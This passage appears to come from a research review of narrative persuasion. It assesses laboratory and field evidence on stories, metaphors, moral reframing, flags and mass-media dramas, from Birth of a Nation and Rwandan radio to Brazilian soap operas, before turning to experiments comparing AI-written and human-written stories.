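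A newer and larger meta-analysis, *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller effect. It covered 77 comparisons, with more than 24,000 participants, from experiments with films, television, radio dramas and podcasts that appeared between 2009 and 2020. Compared with no message or an irrelevant one, a story moved people towards its view by 0.24 standard deviations on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.14 to 0.33. That would be 6 points on the imaginary tax rating. The effect on behaviour, 0.21, was nearly as large as the effect on attitudes.

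The true average may be somewhat lower. When it was unclear which way a story should push people, Rahmani and colleagues recorded the size of the change and ignored its direction, so chance movements in opposite directions added up instead of cancelling out. The average was also higher in laboratory experiments (0.32) than in field experiments (0.11), and the interval for the field experiments included zero. This may be because people in a laboratory have to watch what they are shown, while people at home can look at their phones.

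On the other hand, Rahmani and colleagues looked for the usual sign of selective publication and didn't find it. If journals accept only striking results, small studies should report larger effects than big ones, because a small study needs a large effect to look convincing. In their collection, the size of a study was almost unrelated to the size of its effect.

They also found only a small difference between experiments that measured people immediately (an average effect of 0.27) and those that measured them at least a week later (0.20). But these were mostly different experiments with different stories, and where researchers followed the same people, the effect almost always shrank.

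Chwe's argument about common knowledge suggests that a widely watched drama might change what viewers think other people believe. Across eight studies, the average effect on perceived social norms was only 0.06 (interval −0.19 to 0.30). This is a weak test of Chwe's argument, because someone who watches a film in a laboratory booth has no particular reason to think that her neighbours have seen it.

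Some of the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues include used popular films. Calvert Jones and Celia Paris showed people scenes from dystopian films such as *The Hunger Games* and found that viewers were more willing afterwards to justify radical political action. Material made to entertain was about as persuasive as material made to educate (0.24 and 0.23). But these experiments didn't vary familiarity, so they don't show whether a well-known film persuades better than an equally good unknown one.

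### A story against the same facts without one

It is easier for a story to persuade people more than no message does than to persuade them more than a factual message does. The Harris leaflet competes with the table of costs, and there is surprisingly little evidence on how stories compare with factual messages. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 comparisons between a story and a non-narrative message with equivalent information. The stories did better by 0.23 standard deviations, but the interval ran from −0.13 to 0.60, so a story might have a substantial advantage over a factual message or a slight disadvantage. This small set of comparisons is probably too noisy to be of much use. Taken at face value, average advantages of about 0.24 over no message and 0.23 over a non-narrative message would almost imply that facts without a plot persuade nobody, which is hard to believe.

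Other meta-analyses also offer only weak support for the idea that stories are especially persuasive. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* covers 25 studies with 9,330 participants and reports a correlation of 0.063, or roughly 0.13 standard deviations. Audio and video stories had detectable effects, but printed ones did not. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* links statistics to changes in beliefs and attitudes, and stories to changes in intentions. It proposes that beliefs and attitudes depend more on thinking, while intentions depend more on feeling. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact.

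Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that people are willing to sit through them. In several experiments, participants enjoyed a narrative film more than an informational one on the same subject, such as cervical cancer. No experiment in the collection both compared a story with plain information and let people choose whether to watch, so this remains a guess. If it is right, a persuader who can already make people pay attention gains much less from a story than one who has to compete for their attention.

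### What people remember the next day

Stories may have another advantage that shows only after a delay. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) asked 985 online participants to guess whether a randomly chosen review of a product would be positive. Each participant saw three imaginary products, and a good guess could win $30. For one product, they received a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 reviews were positive. For another, they received a single review with a story, such as one in which a man called Justin is served stale raw fish by a rude waiter and vows never to return. For the third, they received no information.

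The rule from the factory example applies here. Someone who starts with no idea of a product's quality and then sees one negative review should put the chance of a positive one at about (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or a third. Someone who instead sees 4 positive reviews out of 13 should put it at (4 + 1)/(13 + 2), which is also a third. So Justin's dinner and this statistic deserve about the same weight, unless the waiter's rudeness is further evidence about the restaurant.

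Participants gave their guesses at once and again a day later:

| Type of information | Average shift at once | Average shift a day later | Recalled what kind of information it was and whether it was positive or negative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Statistic | 20.6 points | 5.6 points | 27% |
| Story | 18.3 points | 12.3 points | 61% |

The statistics had slightly more influence than the stories on the first day and less than half as much on the second. In the version published two years later, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) reported that statistics lost 73 percent of their influence overnight and stories lost 32 percent. They had announced in advance that they would exclude anyone whose guess moved the wrong way after a statistic. This probably makes the statistics look more influential on the first day and so exaggerates their decline a little, but it can't explain the large gap in what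 people recalled.

Graeber and colleagues think people forget statistics because one statistic is easily confused with another. In further experiments, the gap between stories and statistics grew as the researchers increased the number of products from one to three to six. People remembered a statistic for longer if they were asked to imagine a typical review when they saw it, even though they invented the details. They also forgot similar stories faster than distinct ones.

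That last result suggests that readers may find it harder to remember what a fifth leaflet invoking the Blitz was about, because it resembles the previous four. But a well-known story could also help memory by giving readers something to connect new facts to. The experiments used product reviews, and nobody in them drew on a story the participants already shared, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

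The experiments do show how a story can mislead even when all of it is true. Participants responded sensibly to the story of Justin's bad dinner at first. A day later it was still affecting their guesses, while the effect of better-supported statistics about other products had largely faded. A persuader who knows this can tell a true but unrepresentative story and wait for the effect of better evidence to fade.

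### Crime as a beast or a virus

A metaphor is a much smaller intervention than a story, sometimes a single word. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a report about crime in Addison, an invented American city. One version described crime as a wild beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it, with the same crime figures in both. Roughly three quarters of those who read about a beast wanted more enforcement, compared with a little over half of those who read about a virus. Thibodeau and Boroditsky noted that this gap was wider than the one between Republicans and Democrats.

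*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reproduces the wording of a later version, which began "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison" or "Crime is a virus ravaging the city of Addison". The rest of the text also contained figurative language, such as "defense systems" that had weakened and a city that had "succumbed", which would suit either a beast or a virus.

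Some details of the early experiments suggest how such an effect might work. According to National Geographic's *Is crime a virus or a beast?*, the metaphor made no difference if it came at the end of the report. Thinking up synonyms for "beast" or "virus" before reading a neutral report also had no effect on students. The metaphor seems to guide how readers interpret the facts that follow, since the synonyms should also have worked if merely having beasts in mind made people favour the police. That is closer to Schwartzstein and Sunderam's account of stories as explanations than to the idea that symbols work by stirring up feelings.

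Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* that few readers named the metaphor as an influence on their thinking, and that it affected even people who could no longer remember which metaphor they had read. Readers who can't recall the metaphor can hardly ask themselves whether it swayed them, so its influence is close to what Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum mean by covert.

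But Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in four experiments. They added versions of the text without the supporting figurative language, and in two of the experiments they recorded people's preferences before they read the text. Participants favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever metaphor the text used. A year later, in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that they had replicated their earlier studies with new data. They also noted that public opinion on social issues shifts over time.

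The original team has reproduced the metaphor's effect, but at least one independent team could not. Details such as which policies the questionnaire offers may explain the disagreement. The effect appears to be stronger when the policies are worded with the same metaphor, so that readers choose between "attacking" crime and "treating" it. Some of that increase may only reflect a preference for answers that match the wording of the question.

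Meta-analyses suggest that metaphors in general have a small effect. In 2002 Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard found an average correlation of about 0.07 between metaphorical wording and persuasion, equivalent to a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. In 2019 Britta Brugman, Christian Burgers and Barbara Vis pooled experiments on political metaphors and also found small average effects. The gap of nearly 20 percentage points in the first Addison experiment now looks unusually large.

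### Arguments from the audience's own values

Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to the audience's moral values. The psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer did the best-known experiments on it. They started from the observation that American conservatives tend to care more than liberals about loyalty, authority and purity. In a study published in 2013, they showed people different messages in favour of protecting the environment, including one about harm, with pictures such as a felled forest, and one about purity, with pictures such as a person drinking filthy water. Conservatives who saw the purity message expressed about as much concern for the environment as liberals did.

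In 2015 Feinberg and Willer extended the idea to other issues. Conservatives were more supportive of same-sex marriage after an argument that gay couples were patriotic Americans. Liberals were more supportive of high military spending after an argument that the armed forces help poor people overcome inequality. Feinberg and Willer also asked people to write something that would persuade the other side. Fewer than one in ten liberals appealed to a value especially important to conservatives, and conservatives did no better with liberal values. The skill seems rare among people, which is one reason researchers later wanted to know whether LLMs have it.

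Researchers in other laboratories have reported similar results on climate change and on support for political candidates. But most of these experiments took place online and measured opinions within minutes of the message. They also compared whole arguments, and an argument about filthy water differs from one about felled forests in more than the moral value it appeals to. The effects may also be small. In a study of eleven climate messages in 63 countries, which Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published in 2024, the largest gains from any message were only 2.3 percentage points in belief in climate change and 2.6 in support for climate policies. One of the messages appealed to loyalty, authority and purity, but people received it whatever their own values were, so the study didn't test reframing directly.

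Whether reframing is manipulative depends on the argument. If home care lets families look after their relatives, a conservative who values family has learned something relevant to her decision. A writer who makes this argument without caring whether it is true is careless in Klenk's sense.

### A flag in the photograph

In 2011 the psychologists Travis Carter, Melissa Ferguson and Ran Hassin reported that a single exposure to the American flag could shift people towards the Republican Party for up to eight months. In one experiment, during the 2008 presidential campaign, they put a small flag in the corner of an online questionnaire for half the participants. In another, about 70 people looked at photographs of buildings, some with a flag in them, and then answered political questions. Those who saw the flags gave more Republican answers. The difference was 0.50 standard deviations, twice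 the average that Rahmani and colleagues found for a film or radio drama.

In the Many Labs project, Richard Klein and many colleagues repeated 13 psychological experiments, including the flag experiment with the photographs, at 36 sites with more than 6,000 participants. Most of the effects were replicated, but the flag effect was not. Its average effect size was about 0.03, and the data ruled out anything near 0.50.

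Carter and his colleagues later pooled their own laboratories' flag experiments and argued that the effect had been real but had declined over the years. The flag may well have been more closely tied to the Republicans under George W. Bush than afterwards. That would explain the failure, but so would an original finding that was mostly luck, and researchers cannot repeat the experiment under the conditions of 2008 to check. Earlier experiments by Hassin and others in Israel had found that subliminal flashes of the Israeli flag drew people towards the political centre. If a flag can move people to the right in one country and to the centre in another, researchers have a good deal of freedom in what they count as a success.

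Another experiment in the same Many Labs project did find an effect from a cultural cue. Participants read a statement about liberty attributed to either George Washington or Osama bin Laden. They liked it better when it was attributed to Washington, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. The psychologist Irving Lorge had used the same method in the 1930s, attributing a remark about rebellion to either Jefferson or Lenin. Solomon Asch objected that readers were not being irrational, since "rebellion" means one thing from Jefferson and another from Lenin. His objection also applies to the newer experiment, because the name changes what people think they are judging.

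### Why small experiments give large effects

Suppose that flags in photographs shift people's politics by 0.1 standard deviations. In an experiment with 66 people in two equal groups, the measured difference will vary around 0.1 by chance, with a standard error of √(4/66), or about 0.25. To be statistically significant, the difference has to be about twice the standard error, or roughly 0.5. An experiment of this size can therefore produce a significant result only if the measured difference is about five times the true effect.

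About 7 in 100 such experiments would reach statistical significance, and about one in eight of those would show an effect in the wrong direction. If researchers publish only the significant results, readers will see effects of about 0.5 and conclude that flags have a strong influence. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1, a researcher needs more than 3,000 participants.

Meta-analysis doesn't correct this, because an average of exaggerated results is also exaggerated. The dispute about religious cues shows how hard it is to correct such results afterwards. In 2007 Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan had 50 people unscramble sentences. For half of them, the sentences contained words such as "divine" and "sacred". Each participant then divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. Those who had seen the religious words gave away $4.22 on average, and the others $1.84. In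 2015 Carlos Gomes and Michael McCullough repeated the experiment with several hundred people, after publishing their plan, and found no effect.

Shariff, Norenzayan and two colleagues pooled 93 experiments on religious cues and found an average effect size of 0.40, mainly among religious people. They concluded that the effect remained after correcting for selective publication. Michiel van Elk and colleagues applied two other corrections. One suggested no effect, while the other suggested a real one. Each correction depends on assumptions about which experiments went unpublished, and nobody knows which did. Van Elk and colleagues reasonably concluded that only large replications with plans published in advance could settle the question.

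Small samples can't fully explain why stories have fared better than flags, because Green and Brock's second experiment had only 69 participants. One obvious difference is that people spend longer with stories. A film lasts two hours and a reader may spend ten minutes with Katie, while people looking at a photograph of a building may barely notice the flag. Americans also see flags all the time, so one more adds little to what they have already absorbed.

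A cue probably also has more effect when it is closely related to the question. After "Murder at the Mall", Green and Brock asked about murders and psychiatric patients. After the photographs, Carter and his colleagues asked about politics in general, which participants could connect to the photographs only by association. The Addison experiments fit this explanation, since a metaphor at the start of a report seemed to work and a list of synonyms did not. The statement about liberty also fits, since the famous name was attached to what people were judging. If this is right, a flag beside a table of costs will have little effect, and a story that presents paying the tax as patriotic may have more. No experiment described here has compared the two directly.

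An average effect near zero could also hide opposite reactions to the flag in different groups, as the theory of symbolic politics predicts. To show this, researchers need large samples and must separate the groups in advance. Otherwise, they could use this idea to explain away any failed experiment.

The successful story experiments count only partly as replications. Researchers mostly tried new stories on new subjects, so their results support the general claim that stories persuade but don't confirm any particular experiment. Flag researchers, by contrast, repeated one procedure and found no effect.

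The table ranks the channels roughly by how reliable the evidence is, and then by effect size. Effect sizes are in standard deviations unless the table gives another unit.

| Channel | Typical effect | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Full story, compared with no message | 0.24 overall; 0.32 in laboratories and 0.11 in the field | Good across many stories and countries; less certain outside the laboratory |
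| Famous or hated name attached to a statement | About 0.3 | Good; held up in a large project at many sites |
| Story, compared with a statistic a day later | 6.7 percentage points more influence | Good within one team's series; the stories were product reviews |
| Moral reframing | Moderate in some early experiments; probably smaller in general | Fair; several teams, but mostly online and measured at once |
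| Full story, compared with the same information without a plot | 0.23, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.60 | Unsettled; only 14 comparisons |
| Metaphor | About 0.14 | Mixed; an independent team found no effect of "beast" and "virus" |
| Brief exposure to religious words | 0.40 before correction; possibly zero after it | Disputed; a larger replication of the best-known experiment failed |
| Brief exposure to a national flag | 0.50 at first; about 0.03 in the replication | Poor |

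## Field and historical studies of stories in the mass media

Laboratory experiments suggest that stories can change people's answers to a questionnaire. Studies of real audiences can show whether stories also change what large numbers of people do, sometimes years later. Evidence of how much human-made stories have influenced populations provides a baseline for judging claims about AI-made ones.

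The main difficulty is that audiences choose their stories. If racists were keener than other people to see a racist film, its viewers would be more racist than non-viewers even if the film had no effect. Researchers therefore look for cases where something unrelated to people's opinions, such as a hill that blocks a radio signal, determined who received a story. Sometimes they can assign a story at random themselves.

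### The persuasion rate

One study may count votes and another petitions, so researchers also need a common measure. In a 2010 review, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow used the persuasion rate, which is the share of people reached by a message who change their behaviour because of it, among those not already behaving that way. The formula is

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0).

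Here T is the group with more access to the message and C is the control group. In each group, y is the share that behaves in the relevant way and e is the share exposed to the message. The term y0 is the share that would behave that way without any exposure.

Suppose a British radio station broadcasts a drama about the Harris family. In valleys with good reception, 60 percent of adults hear it, and in valleys where hills block most of the signal, 20 percent do. Later, 35 percent of adults in the first group of valleys and 31 percent in the second sign a petition for the home-care tax. If nobody had heard the drama, 29 percent would have signed. The persuasion rate is

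100 × (0.35 − 0.31)/(0.60 − 0.20) × 1/(1 − 0.29) ≈ 14 percent.

For every hundred adults, 40 extra listeners produced 4 extra signatures, so the drama persuaded one listener in ten to sign. Another 29 of every hundred listeners would have signed anyway, so the drama persuaded 10 of the 71 who would not have, or 14 percent. A gap of only 4 points between the valleys can therefore reflect a fairly strong effect on the people who listened.

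The result depends heavily on the size of the audience, which historians often have to guess. If only 40 percent of adults in the good valleys had listened, the same 4-point gap would imply a persuasion rate about twice as high. The formula also assumes that the drama affected only those who heard it. If listeners talked their neighbours into signing, the formula would count the neighbours' signatures as listeners' signatures.

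### A film and the revival of the Klan

D.W. Griffith's *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) was a three-hour epic about the American Civil War and its aftermath. It portrayed Black men as predators and the Ku Klux Klan, which had disbanded more than forty years earlier, as heroes. About 10 million Americans saw it in its first two years, roughly a fifth of the white adult population. Every adult in the audience knew about the war, so the film comes closer to a shared narrative than any story used in the laboratory experiments.

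Ang (2023) compared racial violence in each county before and after the film *The Birth of a Nation* arrived. Few theatres could accommodate the projectors and orchestra, so companies took the film from town to town for nearly five years. By the end of 1919 it had reached 621 counties, some of them years after others. Ang worked out the arrival dates from newspaper advertisements and trade magazines.

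Lynchings became about four times as likely in the month after *The Birth of a Nation* arrived in a county, and race riots rose by a similar factor. Both were very rare, so the estimated increase in lynchings amounts to three or four across all 621 counties over the five-week month. Neither increase was statistically significant by the usual test (p = 0.06 for lynchings and 0.30 for riots). Ang also shuffled the arrival dates 500 times. Two of the shuffles produced a larger increase in lynchings than the real dates did, and about 7 percent produced a larger increase in riots. The evidence is therefore suggestive for lynchings and weak for riots.

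Ang had more data on the Klan itself, which a preacher named William Simmons refounded six months after the premiere. Because the Klan was defunct just before the film, Ang could not compare its activity before and after, and instead used having a theatre in 1914 as an instrumental variable. Counties with theatres were more likely to get the film. If having a theatre affected the later Klan only through the film, then the film's effect is the difference in Klan chapters between counties with and without theatres, divided by the difference in the share of counties in each group that showed the film.

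By this method, a screening made a county 66 percentage points more likely to have a Klan chapter by 1930. The raw difference was only 31 points, with chapters in 56 percent of counties that showed the film and 25 percent of the rest. Ang thinks the raw difference is too low, partly because his records missed some screenings and partly because distributors favoured prosperous towns, where the Klan recruited less well.

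Ang also checked whether theatres might have helped the Klan in other ways, such as by showing other films. Theatres that opened after the film's tour did not predict Klan chapters. Neither did screenings of *Mickey*, a hugely popular 1918 comedy, once he allowed for the overlap between the two films' routes. In Kansas, where the governor had banned *The Birth of a Nation*, counties with theatres were no more likely to get a chapter than counties without them.

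Evidence from Kansas also weakens the strongest interpretation of these results. No theatre there had shown the film, yet Klan membership was 50 to 100 percent higher than in neighbouring Nebraska and Missouri. Perhaps the film influenced where chapters formed more than how many Americans were willing to join.

Ang puts the persuasion rate at 18 percent, or roughly one new Klansman for every six white, native-born men who saw the film. That is near the top of the range DellaVigna and Gentzkow found in five studies of media and voting, where rates ran from 4.3 to 20 percent and averaged 10.2 percent. Ang's figure rests on a comparison of whole states that was not statistically significant (p = 0.107), and on an estimate that 69 percent of white, native-born men in the counties concerned had bought a ticket.

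The economist Robert Kaestner rejected the causal claims altogether. In *A Critique of “The Birth of a Nation”* (Kaestner, 2023), he called the analysis "ill-conceived and poorly executed" and argued that historians had already explained the Klan's rapid rise and fall. According to Econ Journal Watch (2023), which published the critique, he finished it too late for the editors to invite a reply from Ang in the same issue.

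The dates give some support to the historians' explanation. The Klan had five known chapters by the end of 1919 and more than a thousand by 1925, and its membership grew quickly after it set up a recruiting department in 1920. But recruiters alone don't explain why chapters followed the film's route more closely than the route of *Mickey*. The film probably helped the Klan, but the estimate of 66 percentage points is very uncertain. When Ang split the counties by church membership, the estimate for the less religious half was 101 points, though a probability can't rise by more than 100.

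The film's influence is clearest in the Klan's symbols. The original Klan never burned crosses and had no standard white robe. Both came from the film, and Simmons presented the robes as a tribute to the old Klan. He advertised for recruits next to the film's showtimes in the Atlanta newspapers and marched with his men to the premiere there. A man in a sold-out theatre could hear his neighbours cheer the Klan, so its support there became common knowledge in Chwe's sense. Ang found no effect on how counties voted, so a survey of party preferences might not have detected the change at all.

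In *Reconciliation Narratives*, Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues (2023) studied how the same film spread the Lost Cause, a racist retelling of the Civil War that made heroes of the defeated South. They linked its screenings to more talk of reconciliation between North and South and to more men enlisting in the army. If they are right, the story brought white Americans together in a way that harmed Black Americans.

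### Two kinds of radio in Rwanda

In the spring and summer of 1994, Rwandan soldiers, militias and civilians from the Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The country's most popular radio station, RTLM, urged them on. It told listeners that Tutsis were plotting to rule over them, described killing as self-defence, and called Tutsis cockroaches.

In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used Rwanda's hills to separate the effect of the broadcasts from other causes. The station had probably placed its two transmitters where it expected a sympathetic audience, but whether a village could receive the signal also depended on whether a hill happened to block it. He calculated reception from topographic maps for 1,065 villages and compared villages within the same district, allowing for altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation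 by counting the people whom local courts later prosecuted.

Villages with full RTLM reception had 62 to 69 percent more prosecutions than villages with none. Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, a tenth of the total. About 22,000 of them belonged to the organised militias, including about 16,000 who lived near villages with reception and joined because of what happened there. The broadcasts apparently persuaded some people, who then recruited others. This fits the findings of the political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed perpetrators and concluded that RTLM directly instigated a limited number of attacks but emboldened and coordinated key people. Militia violence rose sharply only once most of a village had reception, perhaps because the broadcasts were then common knowledge there.

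Access to radio alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because reception of Radio Rwanda, the much less inflammatory government station, had no detectable effect on prosecutions. A household survey in which mothers reported how many of their children had died also pointed to more deaths where RTLM's signal was good.

However, prosecutions are an imperfect measure of participation. Where more Tutsis died, fewer witnesses remained to accuse anyone, which would make the station look less harmful than it was. Radio reception is also an imperfect measure of listening, since only about a third of households owned a radio. Critics have argued that reception is a poor proxy, given how Rwandans actually listened to the radio, and that including it doesn't help the model predict violence in villages that weren't used to fit it. The figure of 51,000 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

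Even an exact figure for RTLM's effect would not isolate the effect of its stories, because the station also told listeners that the government would not punish killing or looting and would treat Hutus who refused to take part as accomplices of the enemy. The threat was credible, since militias did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. A man might have joined in because he believed the story of a Tutsi plot, because he wanted his neighbour's cattle, or because he was afraid to refuse.

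Ten years later the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested a radio drama with the opposite purpose, and she could assign the audience at random. The drama, *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), followed two fictional villages through a feud that resembled Rwanda's history, with a pair of lovers from opposite sides. In about a dozen communities, groups of around 40 people gathered every month for a year to listen to recordings. Half the communities heard *Musekeweya* and the other half heard a drama about health. Both sets of people met, listened and talked about what they heard, so a difference between them should come from the stories' content.

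In the results Paluck published in 2009, listeners to *Musekeweya* had hardly changed their personal beliefs about what causes mass violence, the main lesson its makers wanted to teach. But they had changed their sense of how people ought to behave, for example about marriage between groups and speaking up when they disagreed. Paluck then gave each group a tape player and recordings to share. Groups that had heard the health drama tended to leave the equipment with a local official, while those that had heard *Musekeweya* argued more and were more likely to manage it together.

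Because she assigned whole communities, the effective sample was smaller than the number of listeners, and a few unusual villages could have affected the averages. A researcher was also present when her listeners met to hear the programme, which was not the case for most Rwandans who heard it. The pattern still matters for the design of other studies, because a researcher who had asked only about beliefs would have concluded that the story did almost nothing.

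### Dramas about family life

Economists have studied Brazilian soap operas, or *novelas*, that were not intended to persuade viewers. The television network Globo had a near monopoly on producing them, and they drew enormous evening audiences. The families in them were much smaller than real ones. In Globo's popular novelas from 1965 to 1999, 72 percent of the leading female characters under 50 had no children and 21 percent had one, at a time when many Brazilian women had five or six.

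La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, used the fact that the television network Globo reached different parts of Brazil in different years. With census data from 1970 to 1991, they compared births in the same area before and after the signal arrived, allowing for the general fall in fertility. Women in areas with Globo were about half a percentage point less likely to give birth in a given year, a drop equal to 5 percent of the average. The effect was strongest among poorer women and those in the middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that women stopped having children sooner.

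Richer areas tended to get Globo's signal first, but La Ferrara and colleagues found no sign that Globo's choice of markets explained the result. The effect could also have come from television in general, which brought advertisements for consumer goods and something else to do in the evening. To test whether the novelas mattered, they looked at babies' names. Where people could watch Globo, the most popular names for newborns were much more likely to include those of characters in that year's novelas. This shows that parents paid attention to the characters, but not that they copied the size of the characters' families. However, a rival network that relied on imported programmes had no similar effect on births, which suggests that the effect didn't come from television alone.

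An effect of 5 percent is modest compared with the total fall in Brazilian fertility, but it is an effect on one of the most important decisions people make. It came from years of nightly viewing, which a laboratory experiment with a single film cannot reproduce.

In Uganda, the political scientists Donald Green, Anna Wilke and Jasper Cooper ran a field experiment on violence against women and published the results in 2020. They invited people in 112 villages to free screenings of popular films, and more than 10,000 attended. In some villages, chosen at random, the audience also saw short dramas in which a man is violent towards his wife and people who know about it keep quiet. Villagers came for the main films and did not know which dramas they would see, so the researchers could compare similar audiences.

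Several months later, the villagers who had seen these dramas were just as likely as others to excuse violence against wives. But they were more willing to report it to the authorities, especially the women, and fewer women said there had been violence in their own homes. Self-reports on such a private subject are open to doubt. But the dramas encouraged women to speak out, so if they had changed only how honestly women answered, more women should have said there was violence at home.

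The researchers also interviewed villagers who hadn't attended and found little evidence that the effects had spread to them. In Rwanda, by contrast, there were people to spread the story, because militia members had strong reasons to recruit.

### Ordinary campaigns

These results look large compared with those of ordinary political persuasion. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted voters in American general elections, mostly through canvassers, phone calls or mail. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero.

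They found two kinds of exception. Campaigns sometimes changed votes when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked to find voters who would object to them. Contact months before an election also changed people's stated preferences when the effect was measured immediately, but the effect faded by election day. Contact was more likely to work in primaries and referendums, where voters can't rely on party labels. A vote on the home-care tax would be more like a referendum.

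Kalla and Broockman had far less evidence on television and online advertising than on personal contact, so their estimate of zero effect may not hold for every kind of campaigning. It is still the right baseline for judging claims that an AI system has outdone a political campaign. A chatbot that moved votes by one percentage point in a general election would do better than the average canvasser.

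Personal stories may help canvassers too. In experiments published in 2020, Kalla and Broockman had canvassers talk with voters about unauthorised immigrants and transgender people. When the canvassers listened without judging and both people told stories from their own lives, the voters' prejudice fell slightly, by about 0.08 standard deviations, and stayed lower for at least four months. Conversations that used arguments alone had no lasting effect. These were private stories told by strangers, so shared culture can't explain much of the difference.

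### Why the setting matters

Part of the contrast between famous stories and ordinary campaigns comes from how researchers choose what to study. Kalla and Broockman gathered every suitable experiment they could find, including those that found no effect. Ang studied *The Birth of a Nation* because historians already blamed it for the Klan's revival. Few economists will spend years tracing where a forgotten film from 1915 was shown, so the published cases are better evidence of how much a story can do than of a typical story's effect.

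The famous stories also had unusually little competition. Many people who saw Griffith's film had never seen anything longer than a slapstick short. RTLM's listeners had only one other national station, and Brazilians who wanted a soap opera made in Brazil had to watch Globo. By contrast, a voter in an American general election has heard from both parties for months.

Timing and politics matter as much. RTLM broadcast during a war, in the weeks after the president's assassination, when militias were ready to act on what it said. Simmons had an organisation in Atlanta ready for excited filmgoers to join. A natural experiment compares places that a story reached with places that it did not. Even when hills or theatres make exposure nearly random, the comparison measures the story's effect together with the effects of the surrounding circumstances, such as the presence of a recruiter or a militia.

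The best checks compare different content in the same medium, as with *Mickey*, Radio Rwanda and the health drama. They make it hard to argue that any popular film or radio programme would have had the same effect. But content combines plot, characters, symbols, information and instructions, and these checks don't separate them. None of these studies compared RTLM's conspiracy story with a simple announcement that looting would go unpunished, or Griffith's film with an equally spectacular one that praised an unknown organisation. An AI system that wrote a script as gripping as Griffith's would reproduce only one part of what reached those 621 counties, because the film also needed theatres, an audience and the Klan.

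## Experiments with stories and images made by AI

Griffith succeeded partly by telling a gripping story, which is the part an AI system might supply. To test this, researchers have given stories by people and stories by LLMs to similar groups of readers. Most measured how much readers liked the stories or how absorbed they became. Fewer measured what readers believed or decided afterwards, which matters because a reader can enjoy a story without changing her opinions.

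### Absorption and objections

The most direct early test of persuasion came from Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, who ran three experiments and registered their plans in advance. They took stories that social scientists had already used in research and in campaigns. They then gave ChatGPT, at that time running on GPT-4, the descriptions and materials from those studies and had it write its own versions. The abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Written Stories Rated Lower Due to Bias, Not Quality*, gives the pattern in each experiment:

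| Experiment | Absorption in ChatGPT's version, compared with the human one | Counterarguing against ChatGPT's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Similar | Less |
| 2 | Lower | Similar |
| 3 | Similar | Less |

In Green and Brock's theory, readers object less because they are absorbed. In two experiments here, readers objected less to ChatGPT's story than to the human one, although it absorbed them no more. Chu and Liu suggest that ChatGPT's fluency and logical coherence made its stories seem true to life. If so, readers may have raised fewer objections because they found less to object to in the plots. This explanation is closer to Schwartzstein and Sunderam's idea of a story that fits than to Green and Brock's idea of absorption.

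ChatGPT's stories drew fewer objections than the human ones but weren't clearly more persuasive. The two often had about the same effect, which is some further reason to doubt that counterarguing matters as much as the theory suggests.

In University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), Chu concluded that AI is "still weaker at writing engaging stories than people are". That is rather stronger than the results support, since only the second experiment found lower absorption. But the human-written stories were research and campaign material, so matching them is little evidence of how ChatGPT would have compared with a good novelist.

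Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025), in *I, ChatGPT*, used far more stories. They sat 100 German students at computers without internet access and gave each of them 50 minutes to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words on a different topic, such as a creative saleswoman. ChatGPT, running on the older GPT-3.5, wrote on the same 100 topics. Then 380 other people each read one story, without any mention of AI, and rated it on scales from 1 to 7:

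| What readers rated | Students' stories | ChatGPT's stories |
|---|---:|---:|
| Absorption | 4.90 | 4.65 |
| Enjoyment | 4.89 | 4.94 |
| Appreciation (for example, finding it thought-provoking) | 3.59 | 3.59 |
| Novelty | 3.99 | 4.08 |

Only the difference in absorption was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.042). The students' stories scored 0.21 standard deviations higher, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.41. Readers who were more absorbed generally enjoyed their story more, but a study that measured only enjoyment would have missed this small advantage.

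Appel and colleagues think pronouns explain why ChatGPT's stories absorbed readers less than the students' did. Words such as "I", "me" and "my" made up 2.8 percent of the students' stories and 0.2 percent of ChatGPT's, and stories with more personal pronouns absorbed readers more. The explanation is plausible, because a narrator who says "I" gives the reader a point of view. But pronouns weren't assigned at random, and students who write in the first person may also be writing about something they know. If pronouns are the cause, a user could remove most of ChatGPT's disadvantage by asking for a first-person story.

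Neither team tested shared narratives as such. Nina Beguš came nearer in *Experimental narratives* (2023), which compared 250 stories by online workers with 80 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all about someone who creates an artificial human and falls in love with it. The plot is at least as old as the Greek myth of Pygmalion, the sculptor who loved his statue. The AI stories had less imaginative scenarios and language, but they were more progressive about gender roles and sexuality. So an LLM can retell a familiar plot and change its values without being asked to. Beguš did not test how the stories affected readers.

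### When readers prefer the AI story

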